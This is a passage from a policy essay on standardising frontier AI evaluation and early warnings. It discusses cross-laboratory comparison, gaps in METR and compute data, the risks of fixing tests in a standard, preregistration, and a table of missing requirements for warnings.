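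Laboratories also check one another by measuring the same sample. If five laboratories measure the same piece of metal and one gets a different answer, that laboratory probably has a problem. Such cross-checks are rare in AI testing. Costa collected 71 quantitative results on frontier AI progress and found that 52 came from METR's time-horizon programme, so a mistake in METR's tasks or methods could affect most of these results. Costa's preprint has a single author, and the proportion might be different in a broader collection because the preprint covers a chosen sample of 62 AI systems.

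AITE will give different models the same questions, but because NIST does the testing, it won't show how much results depend on the tester. Measuring that would require several laboratories to test the same model independently. Their results could differ widely, since two harness settings nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3's public games. Such differences would be easier to trace if laboratories kept full logs and recorded every setting, as the International Network advises. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) proposes publishing results for each question in a standard format, which would show whether two laboratories disagree on all questions or only a few.

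Costa also found that only 7 of the 62 systems had both a published estimate of training compute and a METR time horizon. Compute estimates were missing for 19 of the 27 closed models, and METR had measured none of the 35 open ones. This leaves very little data for forecasting long-task ability from compute. More would have to come from developers or from tests on open models, since no change in test design can supply it.

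### Whether it is too early for a standard

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes a lack of stable scientific consensus on frontier AI and notes that most existing standards for managing AI risks were written for narrower systems. *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, by Keller, Steed and Bergman of NIST, lists basic questions that are still unanswered, including how well tests before release predict a model's risks and effects afterwards. A standard that required early warning could force companies to use methods that nobody has shown to work.

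A standard can also keep a test in use after it has stopped being useful. The Frontier Model Forum's report lists SWE-bench and MMLU among the benchmarks commonly used to compare models. If a rule had made SWE-bench Verified the official leading indicator, developers would have had to keep running it after OpenAI's audit exposed its faults, until the standards body changed the rule.

Compliance with a standard can also become the goal. Corporate Compliance Insights, writing about the TEVV-Athlon draft, warns that a passing score can create the wrong kind of confidence. Cost is also a concern for small evaluators, and the International Network says it is still an open question which practices they should prioritize.

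These are good arguments against fixing the tests or requiring a pass mark, but much weaker ones against fixing how people record and score warnings. Weather services have replaced their forecasting models many times while still comparing forecasts with the weather that followed. An AI developer could change its benchmarks every year and still publish what it expects, by when, and what would count as being wrong. Howe's proposed minimum standard for training runs works this way, because it applies to any signal.

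The International Network describes preregistration, in which testers fix their method and aims before collecting data, as best practice for AI evaluations. The Frontier Model Forum says it may sometimes be undesirable, because testers often discover flaws in their design only after they have started. A dated log of changes would address most of that concern, because testers could correct a flaw and readers could see whether they did so before or after knowing the result.

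A few developers would take a long time to build up a useful record. A shared record would grow faster, and it should include quiet periods so that someone can calculate a false-alarm rate. This seems worth standardising now, because nobody can reconstruct later what a developer expected before its next model. The table sets the requirements for a warning against the closest provisions in the documents:

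| Requirement | Closest provision | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | International Network: check judges against people and results against published scores | Trials on models with planted abilities |
| Detection limit | International Network: suitable difficulty and enough questions | The weakest ability the test would reliably find |
| Uncertainty | AI 800-2, AI 800-3 and the International Network | Error from joining different versions of a test |
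| Comparison between laboratories | AITE: common data and scoring | Several laboratories testing the same model |
| Alarm line set in advance | Frontier Model Forum and Google DeepMind's framework | A published check of whether the margin was large enough |
| Forecast with a date | EU code of practice | A rule for scoring the forecast |
| Lead time and false-alarm rate | None | A record of alarms, misses and quiet periods |
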